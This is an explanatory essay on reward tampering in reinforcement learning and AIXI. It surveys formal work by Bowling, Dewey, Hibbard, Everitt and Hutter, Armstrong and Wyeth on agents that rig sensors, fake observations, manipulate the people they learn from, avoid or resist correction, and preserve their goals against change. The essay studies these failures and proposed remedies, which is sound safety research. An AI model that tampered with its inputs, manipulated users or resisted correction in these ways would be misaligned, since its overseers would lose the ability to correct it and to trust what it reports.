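In 2004, Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which says that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximizing the expected sum of a received number, the reward. As Bowling and colleagues explain, the hypothesis becomes very ambitious when combined with John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Together they imply that solving reinforcement learning would solve artificial intelligence.

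Bowling and colleagues interpret the reward hypothesis as a claim about what reward can represent rather than about what agents want. They treat a goal as a preference ordering over histories and gambles between histories, and show that a reward function can reproduce this ordering when the ordering satisfies five axioms.

| Axiom | What it requires | A goal that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good. | Promoting justice and happiness, if the two are incomparable |
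| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C. | Preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A |
| Independence | Mixing two prospects with the same chance of a third doesn't change which is better. | Cleaning as many rooms as possible while keeping average noise within a limit |
| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. | Avoiding crashes first, with speed counting only to break ties |
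| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends only on that step. | Using one cloth in the kitchen and a different one in the bathroom |

The noise limit violates independence. Suppose plan A cleans one room exactly at the limit, plan B cleans three rooms but is one unit too loud, and plan C cleans nothing and is one unit below the limit. A is better than B because B exceeds the limit. But a coin flip between B and C is better than a coin flip between A and C, because both keep the average noise within the limit and the flip with B cleans one and a half rooms on average, compared with half a room for the flip with A.

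The first four axioms are the standard ones that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used for expected utility. They guarantee a utility function, and subtraction then turns it into a reward. The fifth is new, and it guarantees a Markov reward, one that depends only on the agent's latest observation and action. Bowling and colleagues prove that a preference ordering satisfies all five exactly when its utility function can take the form

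u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h),

where t·h is the history h with the step t put in front of it. The value of a history is the reward for its first step plus the discounted value of the rest.

An example shows why the fifth axiom is needed. A robot may use either a red or a blue cloth in the kitchen, but must use the other one in the bathroom. A reward that depends only on the bathroom step can't favor both blue after red and red after blue. The reward we got by subtraction can, because it also depends on the kitchen step.

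The collector and the player both satisfy all five axioms. For the collector, r is the number from the cable. For the player, r is 1 when the board shows a win and 0 otherwise, and γ is 1 for both. The theorem therefore covers both an agent that wants its reward signal and one that ignores it, so we can't use it to determine which kind a given machine is.

Bowling and colleagues also consider the case where the preferences belong to a designer, who sends the agent its rewards. The theorem shows that she can express her preferences as a reward function, but not that the agent will come to share them. Her function gives 0 for a lost game even when someone has pressed the button and the cable is carrying a 1, but her agent may care about the signal on the cable.

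Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) criticize the hypothesis on different grounds in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*. (David Abel is an author of both papers.) They point out that a goal expressed as a Markov reward function must obey the five axioms, and that some reasonable goals don't. They follow the philosopher Ruth Chang, who argues that some values have no common measure. A stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length, and a walk on the beach may likewise be better than a breakfast only in some respect. The completeness axiom rules out such values, and the independence axiom rules out some ordinary attitudes to risk. Abel and colleagues want researchers to know what reward can't express and to try other ways of describing goals, but not to abandon reward.

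If they are right, "maximizing reward" in this formal sense isn't even a name for pursuing any goal, because some goals don't fit the axioms. But their criticism concerns what reward can express, and an agent whose goal doesn't fit may still want only its reward signal. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives a reward of 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If it dislikes variation in its total strongly enough, it chooses 1 after a 0 and 0 after a 1, so the total is always 1. No Markov reward function can make this the best policy for an agent that simply maximizes the expected sum. Yet the agent in their example cares only about its reward signal, whereas the player fits the axioms and doesn't care about the signal at all.

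### Wanting reward for the sake of something else

Critics have objected that an agent might pursue a high score for some further reason, as a person does who enjoys video games or likes to beat others. Cohen replied that his argument doesn't need reward to be the agent's final goal. If an agent uses its rewards to work out what success is, and then pursues success, it is deliberately optimizing reward, whatever its deeper reason. He compared this to predicting that Edward Snowden would probably be caught and jailed if he tried to enter the White House, which we can do without knowing why he went.

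This is correct for some predictions. Suppose the chess programs' operator will let whichever program has the higher total from the cable play another 100 games, and only the player has a button. If the player doesn't press the button, it has an even chance of being chosen and expects 6 + 0.5 × 60 = 36 wins. If it does, it is almost sure to be chosen and expects about 5.4 + 60, or 65. So the player presses the button, although it has no final desire for reward. An observer could have predicted this correctly knowing only that the player was pursuing a high total.

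The prediction fails once a high total stops being useful. Suppose the player has secured its 100 games and the operator has stopped looking at the scores. Pressing again would cost it 0.6 of a win and gain it nothing, so it plays. The collector would press again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on egoism discusses a similar test for people, which is whether a desire for something other than one's own welfare fades once it no longer serves that welfare. (The entry says that evidence of such fading has not been forthcoming.)

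Cohen predicts a catastrophe in which the agent goes on securing its reward signal for a million years, against people and then against comets. To predict that, rather than a single attempt to get reward, we do need to know why the agent wants reward. For example, if Snowden only wanted to deliver a letter, he would go home once a guard agreed to take it.

An agent that wants reward only as a means could still be dangerous. For example, an agent that wants to win games might try to take control of its reward button, or of the whole training process, to stop its operator from retraining it into a program that doesn't care about winning. But the operator would have to bargain with it differently. A guarantee of maximum reward might persuade an agent that wants reward for its own sake to cooperate, whereas the game-playing agent would want a guarantee of more games.

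## Does giving the agent goals about the world remove the incentive to tamper?

A chess program whose goal is to win has no reason to press a button that only changes its reward. Since 2011, several researchers have tried to design similarly indifferent agents by replacing reward with some other goal. Their designs remove the reason to seize the reward signal for its own sake. But depending on how the designer defines the new goal, the agent may still have reason to fake its observations, influence what it learns about its goal, or stop people from correcting it.

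### Scoring the future with today's program

Suppose the household robot contains a program that reads a history and prints a score, which is high if the floor gets clean. If the robot treats the score as a reward and tries to make tomorrow's output high, it has a reason to rewrite the program so that it always prints 1. The robot could instead use today's program to score each future it considers. Today's program gives a low score to any future with a dirty floor, so the robot has nothing to gain from rewriting it.

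Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed agents of the second kind. A utility function U scores complete histories, and the agent takes the action a that maximizes

Σ P(h | a) · U(h), summed over the possible histories h.

Dewey complained that reinforcement learning has "no language in which to express alternative final goals". In this formula, U can express any goal that a history can reveal. But the formula protects only the scoring program, not the information it reads. If U depends only on camera images, the goal is still input-based, and the robot can still satisfy it with a delusion box.

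A designer may also not know the right utility function. Dewey therefore lets the agent keep a pool of candidates and use evidence to choose among them. It then maximizes

Σ P(h | a) · Σ P(U | h) · U(h),

where the inner sum runs over the candidates. The weight P(U | h) is the one the agent would give to U after living through h. The forum post *Value learners & wireheading* motivates this rule with a drone that has to bring you a sandwich, either at work or at home.

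Suppose the drone gives equal weight to two candidate goals. One scores 1 for a sandwich at your home, and the other scores 1 for a sandwich at your workplace. Flying straight to either place has an expected score of 0.5. Phoning you first lowers the score by 0.1 because the sandwich gets cold, but after the call the drone will know which goal is right. Phoning is therefore worth 0.9 if the drone scores the delivery with the weights it will have after the call. With its present weights, a delivery to the place you named would be worth only 0.5, or 0.4 after subtracting for the cold sandwich, so the drone would never phone.

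Using future weights also gives the agent a reason to influence them. Suppose your home is so far away that a delivery there scores only 0.6. An honest question is then worth 0.7 on average, after the penalty for calling. But if the drone asks "To the office, as usual?", you always say yes without thinking. If the drone counts any yes as proof that you want the delivery at the office, the leading question is worth 0.9. The designer could prevent this by making P(U | h) depend on how the drone asked, so that a yes to a leading question doesn't count as evidence. But the designer would have to anticipate every way of getting a misleading answer. Armstrong (2015) studied the general problem in *Motivated Value Selection*, where an agent's current values give it a reason to manipulate how it acquires new ones.

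### Scoring a model of the world

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Bill Hibbard proposes that the utility function take the agent's model of the world as its input. He gives the example of his dogs. He can't see or hear them, so he believes they are resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. He cares about their happiness, and he judges it from his mental model of the house, which he built from earlier observations.

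His agent starts with a training period in which it learns how its environment works. It then takes the single program q that best explains its history, and looks in q for something that matches the designer's description of the goal. From then on, the utility of a history h is

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z), summed over z,

where z is a possible sequence of hidden states of the modeled world. The agent asks, in effect, how well things are probably going out there, given everything it has done and seen.

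One of Hibbard's two worked examples can be thought of as a lamp in another room. The lamp stays on or off for four steps and then switches to a random state. At each step the agent guesses the lamp's next state and scores 1 if it is right. It watches the lamp through a camera, but a delusion box can replace the camera's image with any other. With the unaltered image, the agent is right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the fourth, for an average of 3.5/4 = 0.875. If it leaves the box on, it can't see the lamp and averages 0.5. An agent whose goal was to make the *image* match its guess could score 1 at every step by using the box.

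Hibbard's agent gains nothing from using the box, because a fake picture doesn't change the lamp. Using the box would also deprive it of the camera observations it needs to guess well. This second reason to avoid the box disappears if the lamp follows a fixed pattern. Hibbard notes that an agent that has learned an accurate model of a deterministic environment places no extra value on further observations. Such an agent would be indifferent to the box. That does no harm as long as the model is right, but if the model is wrong, an agent that has stopped looking won't find out.

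Like Ring and Orseau's knowledge agent, the agent can discount a fake picture because it has a record of its own actions. Hibbard shows that this works in his two examples but acknowledges that he has no proof for a broad class of agents.

### When the model is wrong

The lamp example works only if the agent's model represents the lamp separately from the picture of the lamp. Hibbard's agent learns this distinction during training by using the box to replace the picture for a step or two. When it switches the box off, it finds the lamp in the same state as before, so something other than the picture must have stored that state.

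An agent that had never tried the box would lack this evidence. The simplest model of its data might contain one variable that represented both the lamp and the picture, and the designer's description "the lamp" would then match that variable. If the agent later discovered that it could control the variable with the box, it would expect a score of 1 per step from doing so. This is Cohen's problem of distal and proximal hypotheses, except that the uncertainty is about what "lamp" refers to rather than what causes reward. More experience might lead the agent to model the lamp and the picture separately, and Hibbard expects the match between description and model to change as the agent learns. But the design doesn't guarantee that the description will eventually match the variable for the lamp.

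Labeled examples would be of limited help, because the category "scenes that the designer marked as clean" fits every label, including any the designer got wrong.

A wrong model can also cause harm without any tampering. In his 2013 note, Hibbard imagines an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots itself while trying to dry its hair. He considers such failures much simpler than wireheading. That is true of the pistol mistake, but a model that is accurate about pistols and hair dryers can still fail to distinguish a clean floor from whatever has always accompanied one.

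### Reward as evidence about a goal

In Hibbard's approach, the designer has to describe the goal. Reward is more convenient because people only have to show how satisfied they are. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, tried to keep this convenience without making reward the goal. Their agent assumes that a true utility function over states of the world produces its rewards, and it uses the rewards to infer that function.

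In their setting, the agent takes one action and receives one reward. B(s | a) is its probability that action a leads to state s, and B(r | s) is its probability of observing reward r in that state. A state includes the condition of the agent's sensors, so a state with a rigged sensor is different from one with an honest sensor. C(u) is the weight the agent gives to a candidate utility function u, and C(u | s, r) is the weight it would give to u after observing r in s. The value of an action is

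V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · B(r | s) · C(u | s, r) · u(s), summed over s, r and u.

An agent that simply maximizes V(a) behaves exactly like a reward maximizer, even though V(a) looks like the value of a goal about the world. Once the agent has observed reward r in state s, the only candidate utility functions left are those with u(s) = r. Its average estimate of the utility is therefore r, and V(a) equals the expected reward.

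Everitt and Hutter's chess example shows how this happens. The agent can bring about a neutral result or lose, and it can also rig its sensor. It has two candidates for the true utility function.

| Candidate | Weight | Utility of a neutral result | Utility of losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing is bad | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| Losing is good | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the agent loses and rigs the sensor to show 1. Only the second candidate predicts a reward of 1 after a loss, so the agent would become certain that losing is good. It therefore values this plan at 1, compared with 0 for a neutral result, and chooses to lose and fake the evidence.

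To prevent this, Everitt and Hutter allow only actions that satisfy a condition on the agent's own beliefs. An action a is *consistency preserving* if

B(r | s) = C(r | s) for every reward r and every state s with B(s | a) > 0,

where C(r | s) is the total weight of the candidates for which u(s) = r. In other words, the agent must expect each reward exactly as strongly as its uncertainty about the goal warrants. If it rigs the sensor to show 1 after a loss, it expects a 1 with certainty, but only a third of the weight is on candidates that predict a 1. The action is therefore forbidden. With an honest sensor the two probabilities agree, by an assumption that the designer has to make true.

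They then prove that for every permitted action the value reduces to

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s), summed over s and u.

The reward has dropped out of the calculation because, under the condition, the agent expects its weights after seeing the reward to equal, on average, its present weights. It therefore can't gain by planning to have a reward change its weights, though it can still learn from the reward it actually gets. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. Deciding to look shouldn't make you more confident that there is milk, but seeing the milk should. In the chess example, losing is now worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral result.

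The designer doesn't need a list of forbidden tricks, which is an advantage over the sandwich drone. Everitt and Hutter also tested the idea in a toy world with five ordinary states, four ways the sensor could behave and ten candidate utility functions. The reward maximizer always chose a state where the sensor was stuck at the maximum reward of 3. The other agent worked out its initial weights from two states where the sensor was known to be accurate, and under most settings the condition left it only states with an accurate sensor to choose from.

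The theorem covers only a single action, and Everitt and Hutter left the case of multiple actions as an open question. It also shows only that the agent has no incentive to tamper, which doesn't rule out tampering. Both candidates predict 0 after a neutral result, so an action that left the sensor stuck at 0 would satisfy the condition, although it would ruin any later learning. Everitt and Hutter expect that tampering usually takes effort, which the agent won't make for no gain.

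I think the most serious gap is that the hedonist assumption can return as one of the candidate utility functions. One such function scores a state by the reward the sensor shows in it. This is formally a utility function over states, since the sensor is part of the state, and no observed reward can be evidence against it. An agent that gave it enough weight would want to rig the sensor for its own sake. The designer can exclude it by admitting only functions that ignore the condition of the sensor, but this requires identifying which part of the agent's internal representation describes the sensor. Everitt and Hutter introduced their condition because this may be impossible in something like a neural network. They suggest that functions that score the sensor's reading might get too little weight to matter.

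### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of tampering. The *reward function* is the program that turns information about the world into a reward. An agent can tamper with this program or people's updates to it, or it can tamper with the program's *inputs*. A remedy for one kind of tampering may not prevent the other.

They illustrate both with a grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants +1 for each diamond there and −1 for each rock. In the first version, the reward function's two settings, one for rocks and one for diamonds, are reversed, so it rewards rocks and penalizes diamonds. If the agent visits the user's square, the user corrects both settings. The agent can also flip each setting itself by standing on a particular square.

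Suppose the board has one diamond and two rocks, and compare three plans by the final position.

| Plan | Reward the agent would receive | Score by the initial function | Score by the intended function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set both payments to +1 and deliver everything | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Avoid the user and deliver both rocks | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Visit the user and deliver the diamond | 1 | −1 | 1 |

A standard reward maximizer goes by the first column of numbers and rewrites the function. Everitt and colleagues consider an agent that goes by the second column. At step k, the standard agent maximizes

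R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ₊₁) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₘ),

where S is the state of the board and Θ stands for the settings at each step. The alternative is to maximize

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₖ),

which judges every future state by the settings in force now. They call this current-reward-function optimization and trace it to Schmidhuber's work on Gödel machines. It is the same idea as running today's program on tomorrow's world. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) builds it into a practical reinforcement learning algorithm.

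This agent doesn't flip the settings, because by today's settings a delivered diamond counts against it. But it may still go out of its way to avoid the user. If it foresees that a correction would make its later self deliver the diamond instead of the rocks, preventing the correction scores higher under today's function. It then follows the second plan, which is the worst of the three for the designer.

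Everitt and colleagues therefore describe a variant that plans as if it will keep using its current reward function, even if that function is changed. This agent has no incentive to avoid the user or seek the user out. On their board, its route leads past the user, who corrects the function, and the agent then collects diamonds as intended. If its route didn't pass the user, it would deliver rocks until someone came to correct the function.

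These results depend on the assumption that the settings affect the world only through the agent's actions. If other parties could read the settings, the agent might change them to convince those parties that it would cooperate. For the agent that foresees corrections, Everitt and colleagues also assume that the settings carry no information about the world. If they did, the agent might change them just to learn something from the user's reaction.

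### Pictures of diamonds

In the second version of the grid, the function is correct and nobody can alter it. It counts the diamonds that appear in the goal area, but its only input is the agent's view, which covers four squares at a time. The agent can add a fake diamond to this view by visiting certain squares, as if it had taped a small picture to its camera lens. If it adds a fifth, all the fake diamonds disappear.

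If all four visible squares lie in the goal area, four fake diamonds are worth 4, while a single real diamond is worth 1. Judging the plan by today's function doesn't help, because today's function also gives 4 to a view of four diamonds. In the first version, tampering changed a future function but didn't affect the score today's function gave the plan. Here, as with the delusion box, tampering changes the input to today's function.

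One remedy is a reward function that depends on the whole history of actions and observations. Everitt and colleagues show that a suitable one exists if some fixed way of acting reliably does the task. On their board, it could reward the agent only for moving one step up, then one step right, and then stopping. But a designer who knew those moves could program them directly.

Hibbard's alternative remedy is a reward function that takes the agent's beliefs about the board as input. An agent that remembers taping up four pictures still believes that there is one diamond. Everitt and colleagues conclude that this prevents input tampering only if the function interprets the beliefs correctly. Suppose the agent represents its beliefs as two numbers, and (0.9, 0.1) means that the diamond is probably in the goal area. After further training, the agent might represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9).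 An unchanged reward function would then encourage the opposite behavior, although nothing on the board had changed. An agent that foresaw this might try to protect its goal by refusing to learn and keeping its old model of the world. The designer could avoid this conflict by updating the function together with the model, or by making the agent plan as though its model would never change.

### Keeping a goal while the model changes

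A designer who noticed that two numbers had been swapped could swap them back, but a better theory of the world may not contain the objects that the agent's goal refers to. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that learned classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects. Before it can plan, it has to decide what its goal now means.

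AIXI never faces this crisis because its goal refers only to its percepts, and the set of possible percepts stays the same whichever theory of the world it adopts. Critics of the hedonist assumption seldom mention this advantage. De Blanc acknowledges it but still rejects the approach, because designers care about changes in the world and reward is only a proxy for those changes that the agent may try to manipulate.

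De Blanc proposes translating the goal from the old model to the new one. In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four locations, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Then it discovers that there are five locations. To test a possible translation, de Blanc translates a state from either model into the other, predicts the effect of a move there, translates the result back and compares it with the direct prediction. A search program adjusted the translation to make the mismatch small. The best of ten runs matched the ends with the ends and divided the new middle location about equally between the two old inner ones. The right-hand end kept its score of 1, and every other location got 0.

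This is the answer most people would give, but the two corridors differ by only one location. De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and too slow for large models, and he wrote the paper to raise the question. A similar method would probably work for a robot that learned more about floors. It is much less clear how to translate a goal like "make people happy" into a model that describes people in terms the designer has never thought of.

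### Choosing which parent to ask

The sandwich drone gained by asking a leading question. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) worked out when an agent that learns its goal as it acts has an incentive to do this. In their example, what a parent says determines whether a child will become a banker or a doctor, and the child finds banking much easier. In the grid version, a banker gets a reward of 10 for money, a doctor gets 1 for a stethoscope, and each move subtracts 0.1 from the reward. The father stands one square from the start, and the mother stands two squares away. The agent adopts the goal named by whichever parent it asks first. If it asks neither, it gives both goals equal weight. Armstrong and colleagues treat the mother's answer as correct.

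| What the agent expects | What it does | Value by its own reckoning | Actual value | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answer is an independent coin flip | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first case, the agent already knows what the mother will say, but the banker's goal doesn't count in full until the agent hears her say it. The detour is wasteful because going straight to the money would have scored higher under both the banker's goal and the doctor's. In the second case, the agent knows that asking would make it a doctor, so it avoids asking.

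Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *riggable* if the agent's choice of actions changes the goal it ends up with on average. The first two cases are riggable. The third is not, because the chance of "banker" is one half whichever parent the agent asks, but the agent still asks the wrong parent. Armstrong and colleagues call a process *uninfluenceable* if facts about the environment determine the right goal, so that the agent can only discover it. For instance, if the parents were certain to agree, asking either one would reveal the same fact.

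A second example shows how an agent can exploit a process that is unriggable but open to influence. A coin flip decides whether the agent will play white or black at chess, and it normally wants its own side to win. Before the flip, it can swap the goals so that it will want the other side to win. The chance that it ends up wanting white to win is one half either way. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning. If the agent wins 60 percent of its games when it tries to win and loses 99 percent when it tries to lose, swapping raises its expected score from 0.6 to 0.99.

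Everitt and Hutter's condition for value reinforcement learning has to hold in every state an action might lead to. They asked whether it would be enough for the condition to hold on average over those states. The chess agent reverses its goal even though its beliefs about that goal are preserved on average, which is a reason to keep the stricter version.

Armstrong and colleagues offer a general repair. If you tell an agent to pursue whatever goal somebody writes in an envelope an hour from now, it can write the goal itself. If you tell it to pursue the goal that somebody *would have* written if you had never switched it on, it learns nothing about its goal by writing in the envelope. In the grid, the repaired agent achieves the best possible value in all three cases.

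The repair makes it harder for people to change their minds. Armstrong and colleagues say that a process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so people would have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. Everitt and colleagues add that an agent with the repair may ignore a genuine correction if nobody would have made it in the imagined case. The repair also doesn't stop the agent from seeking information in unwelcome ways. An agent that sincerely wants to know what its user prefers might interrogate the user by force.

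### Failures that don't require the hedonist assumption

Only the incentive to seize the reward signal for its own sake requires the hedonist assumption. Any goal defined in terms of an agent's inputs can give the agent a reason to fake its observations, and any goal it learns from evidence it can influence may give it a reason to influence that evidence. Two other failures can occur even if the designer fixes the goal in advance and defines it in terms of the world.

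First, the goal may be the wrong one. For example, filling as many dustbags as possible is a goal about the world, but a robot can pursue it by emptying full bags onto the carpet and refilling them. Everitt and colleagues say that their designs do not solve the problem of specifying a good reward function.

The second is that the agent may resist correction. Hibbard proves that an agent which can rewrite itself will keep its utility function if it discounts the future at a constant rate, its environment can't read or alter its program, and it changes itself only for a strict improvement. The agent judges any replacement by its present function, and it is already doing the best it can by that function. The proof works for every utility function, whether the agent wants reward or diamonds.

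This protects a good goal. In his 2013 note, Hibbard says that he doesn't become a methamphetamine addict because he can foresee that he would stop caring about his health and his wife, and he cares about them now. His reason would apply even if the drug didn't shorten his life, whereas Hutter's argument that AIXI would avoid drugs relied on the reward it would lose by dying early.

The same foresight is dangerous when the goal is bad, as with the agent that walked around the user to keep collecting rocks. The variant that ignores future changes to its function has no incentive to prevent them, but it also has no reason to protect a good function from an accident or an intruder. Everitt and colleagues leave the designer to decide whether it matters more to protect the function or to be able to change it.

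## What changes when AIXI is given a utility function other than reward?

Dewey's formula scores complete histories, but AIXI's predictor doesn't always supply them, because some of its programs print percepts for a while and then stop. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter extend AIXI to a wide class of utility functions on histories, and most of the difficulty comes from these incomplete histories.

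Hutter originally chose reward because it can convey almost any task, but Wyeth and Hutter now treat it as a limitation. They cite Hutter's paper with Cohen and Osborne for the claim that AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense, whatever form of reward they chose. If so, better rewards wouldn't solve the problem, and the creators would want an agent whose final goal they can specify separately from reward. Wyeth and Hutter add that developers now train leading models mainly by next-token prediction, although reinforcement learning still plays an important role, so a general theory has less reason to assume that every agent's goal is reward.

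An AIXI agent with a general utility function u predicts and plans as AIXI does, but it maximizes the expected value of u(h), where u can depend on every action and percept in the history h. The percepts need not include a reward. Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents are a special case.

### Programs that stop printing

Suppose three programs still fit the household robot's history, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. After the robot vacuums for a minute, the first program prints a picture of a clean floor, the second prints a picture of a dirty floor, and the third loops forever and prints nothing. The probabilities of the two pictures add up to only 0.8.

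Nobody can remove all such programs in advance, because no general method can tell whether a program will keep printing. This is a form of the halting problem. AIXI's predictor is therefore a *semimeasure*, meaning that its probabilities can add up to less than 1.

In Hutter's original equation, a program counts only if it prints percepts all the way to the last step. If a program stopped after giving the robot five rewards, those five would earn no credit. Wyeth describes this problem in an earlier informal account, *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory*, and prefers a formula that does credit them:

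V = Σ γₜ · rₜ · ν(hₜ), summed over all steps t and all histories hₜ of length t.

Here rₜ is the last reward in hₜ, γₜ is its discount weight, and ν(hₜ) is the probability that the agent's policy produces hₜ. A history that ends after five steps contributes only five rewards, as if the agent received a reward of 0 at every later step.

A theorist who adds up rewards can use this formula without noticing that it assigns a value to the missing future. With a general utility function, she has to choose that value herself. Suppose she gives the robot −1 for each picture of a dirty floor and scores an unfinished history by the pictures it contains so far. The robot can then avoid all further penalties if its history ends, so it may prefer that to cleaning the floor.

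### A safe reward of 1 or a risky reward of 2

Wyeth and Hutter give an example with two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 1. The risky one gives 2, but half the time no percept arrives and the history ends. The reward at step t has a weight of 2⁻ᵗ, so the weights of all the steps add up to 1. The values of always playing safe and always taking the risk are

safe: 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1

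risky: 2 × (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 + 1/8 × 1/8 + …) = 2 × 1/3 = 2/3.

The second line multiplies each weight by the chance that the history lasts that long. The agent plays safe.

Now let each missing step be worth d instead of 0. Under the risky policy, step t is missing with probability 1 − 2⁻ᵗ, so the missing steps add

d × Σ 2⁻ᵗ(1 − 2⁻ᵗ) = d × (1 − 1/3) = 2d/3.

The risky policy is then worth (2 + 2d)/3, which is more than 1 when d is above 1/2.

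| Value of each missing step | Safe policy | Risky policy | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 0 | Safe |
| 0 | 1 | 2/3 | Safe |
| 1/2 | 1 | 1 | Equal |
| 1 | 1 | 4/3 | Risky |

Mixing the two actions doesn't help, because the agent faces the same choice at every step it reaches. The environment and the agent's beliefs are the same in every row.

A designer can cause the same reversal by accident. If she subtracts 1 from both rewards and leaves missing steps at 0, the safe policy is worth 0 and the risky one is worth 1/3. In ordinary reinforcement learning, where the probabilities add up to 1, subtracting the same amount from every reward does not change which policy is best. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved that if no reward is negative, an agent that knows its environment avoids any action that is certain to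 end its history at once, as long as some other action has a positive value. They also proved that if all rewards are negative, the agent takes such an action whenever one is available.

They suggest that designers might use this as a safety measure. An agent with negative rewards would have a reason to destroy itself once it could, and it might do so before it improved itself enough to threaten people. They acknowledge that such an agent would also be a risk, since it might not choose a safe way to destroy itself.

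### Does the end of a history mean death?

Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. An AIXI-like agent chooses each action based on a history that ends in a percept, so it can't act again if no percept arrives. They also prove that the agent would behave the same way if, instead of stopping, the environment put it in a permanent state with a reward of 0.

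On this reading, survival makes the agent overconfident. Suppose the robot starts by giving equal weight to the hypothesis that each trip down the stairs has a 10 percent chance of killing it and the hypothesis that the stairs are safe. If it survives 50 trips, the odds on the dangerous hypothesis fall to 0.9⁵⁰, or about 1 to 194, even if the stairs are dangerous. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying on the course it actually follows goes to zero. It can still expect to die if it does something it has never tried, such as driving off the balcony.

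Wyeth doubts that the end of a history has much to do with death. AIXI's predictor doesn't represent the machine that AIXI runs on. In Wyeth's informal account, histories are likely to end at points that are simple to describe, many of which are unrelated to damage to the agent. For example, a short program might stop after exactly 1,024 percepts, while the robot is sitting safely in its dock. The agent could also expect its hardware to be destroyed without expecting its history to end. It might predict that it will receive black images forever and that its actions will no longer have any effect.

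Wyeth and Hutter offer another reading, in which the missing probability represents ignorance. A program that stops fails to predict what comes next, but the world may go on. The robot in the earlier example should then expect some picture to arrive, although the third program doesn't help it predict which one.

### The Choquet integral

If the missing 0.2 represents ignorance, the agent still has to decide how to treat it. Suppose the next picture is the last, and the history will score 3 if that picture shows a clean floor and 1 if it shows a dirty one.

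| Treatment of the missing 0.2 | Expected score |
|---|---|
| The history ends and scores 0 | 0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.8 |
| All of it goes to the dirty picture | 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2 |
| The two pictures share it in proportion to their weights | (0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 1)/0.8 = 2.25 |
| All of it goes to the clean picture | 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 = 2.4 |

The second row is the Choquet integral, a way of averaging when the probabilities don't add up to 1, which Wyeth and Hutter take from the theory of imprecise probability. For scores that are never negative, one can calculate an ordinary average by adding up, over all levels b, the probability that the score is at least b. The Choquet integral does the same, but it counts missing probability toward a level only if every possible continuation reaches that level. Both pictures score at least 1, so the levels from 0 to 1 have probability 1 and contribute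 1. Only the clean picture scores more, so the levels from 1 to 3 have probability 0.5 and contribute 2 × 0.5 = 1. The total is 2.

Wyeth also describes this as a game against an opponent called Murphy, who assigns the missing probability to make the score as low as possible. Murphy can assign it only to continuations of the history in which it went missing, and can't undo rewards the agent has already received or change the probabilities that the programs provide.

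In the example with the risky reward, the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, so the worst Murphy can do is give the agent a reward of 1 at every missing step. The risky policy is then worth 4/3, as in the last row of the earlier table, and the agent takes the risk. If the designer adds 0 to the possible rewards, the value falls to 2/3 and the agent plays safe, even if neither action ever gives a 0. So the designer still has to make a choice under the ignorance reading, because the range of rewards she allows determines how bad the unknown can be.

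Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet integral of discounted reward equals the standard value when rewards are never negative and can be 0. The two readings therefore lead to the same behavior for an ordinary AIXI with rewards between 0 and 1. The behavior differs if the designer subtracts 1 from every reward. Under the death reading, ending becomes the best possible outcome. Under the ignorance reading, the worst possible reward drops from 0 to −1 along with the others, so the agent's ranking of policies doesn't change. An agent that follows the ignorance reading would have no new reason to destroy itself, and the safety measure that Martin and colleagues suggested would not work on it.

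Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that the ignorance reading, in which the agent doesn't know what comes next, doesn't itself justify assuming the worst. One commenter on Wyeth's account argued that AIXI can't steer events it is ignorant about, so they will probably turn out worse than those it can. This is a reason to expect mediocre results, but not the worst possible ones. Wyeth sees more promise in a technical argument. A short program can behave normally up to some simple point and then print the worst percepts forever, so the universal prior already gives such continuations substantial weight. But another short program can print the best percepts forever, and Wyeth notes that the argument may support giving weight to both extremes.

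A designer could also want an agent to be pessimistic for safety, as Cohen did with his agent that defers to a mentor. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes a similar variant of AIXI, which learns to expect high rewards and then avoids new situations where it can't rule out low ones.

### Which goals have a best policy?

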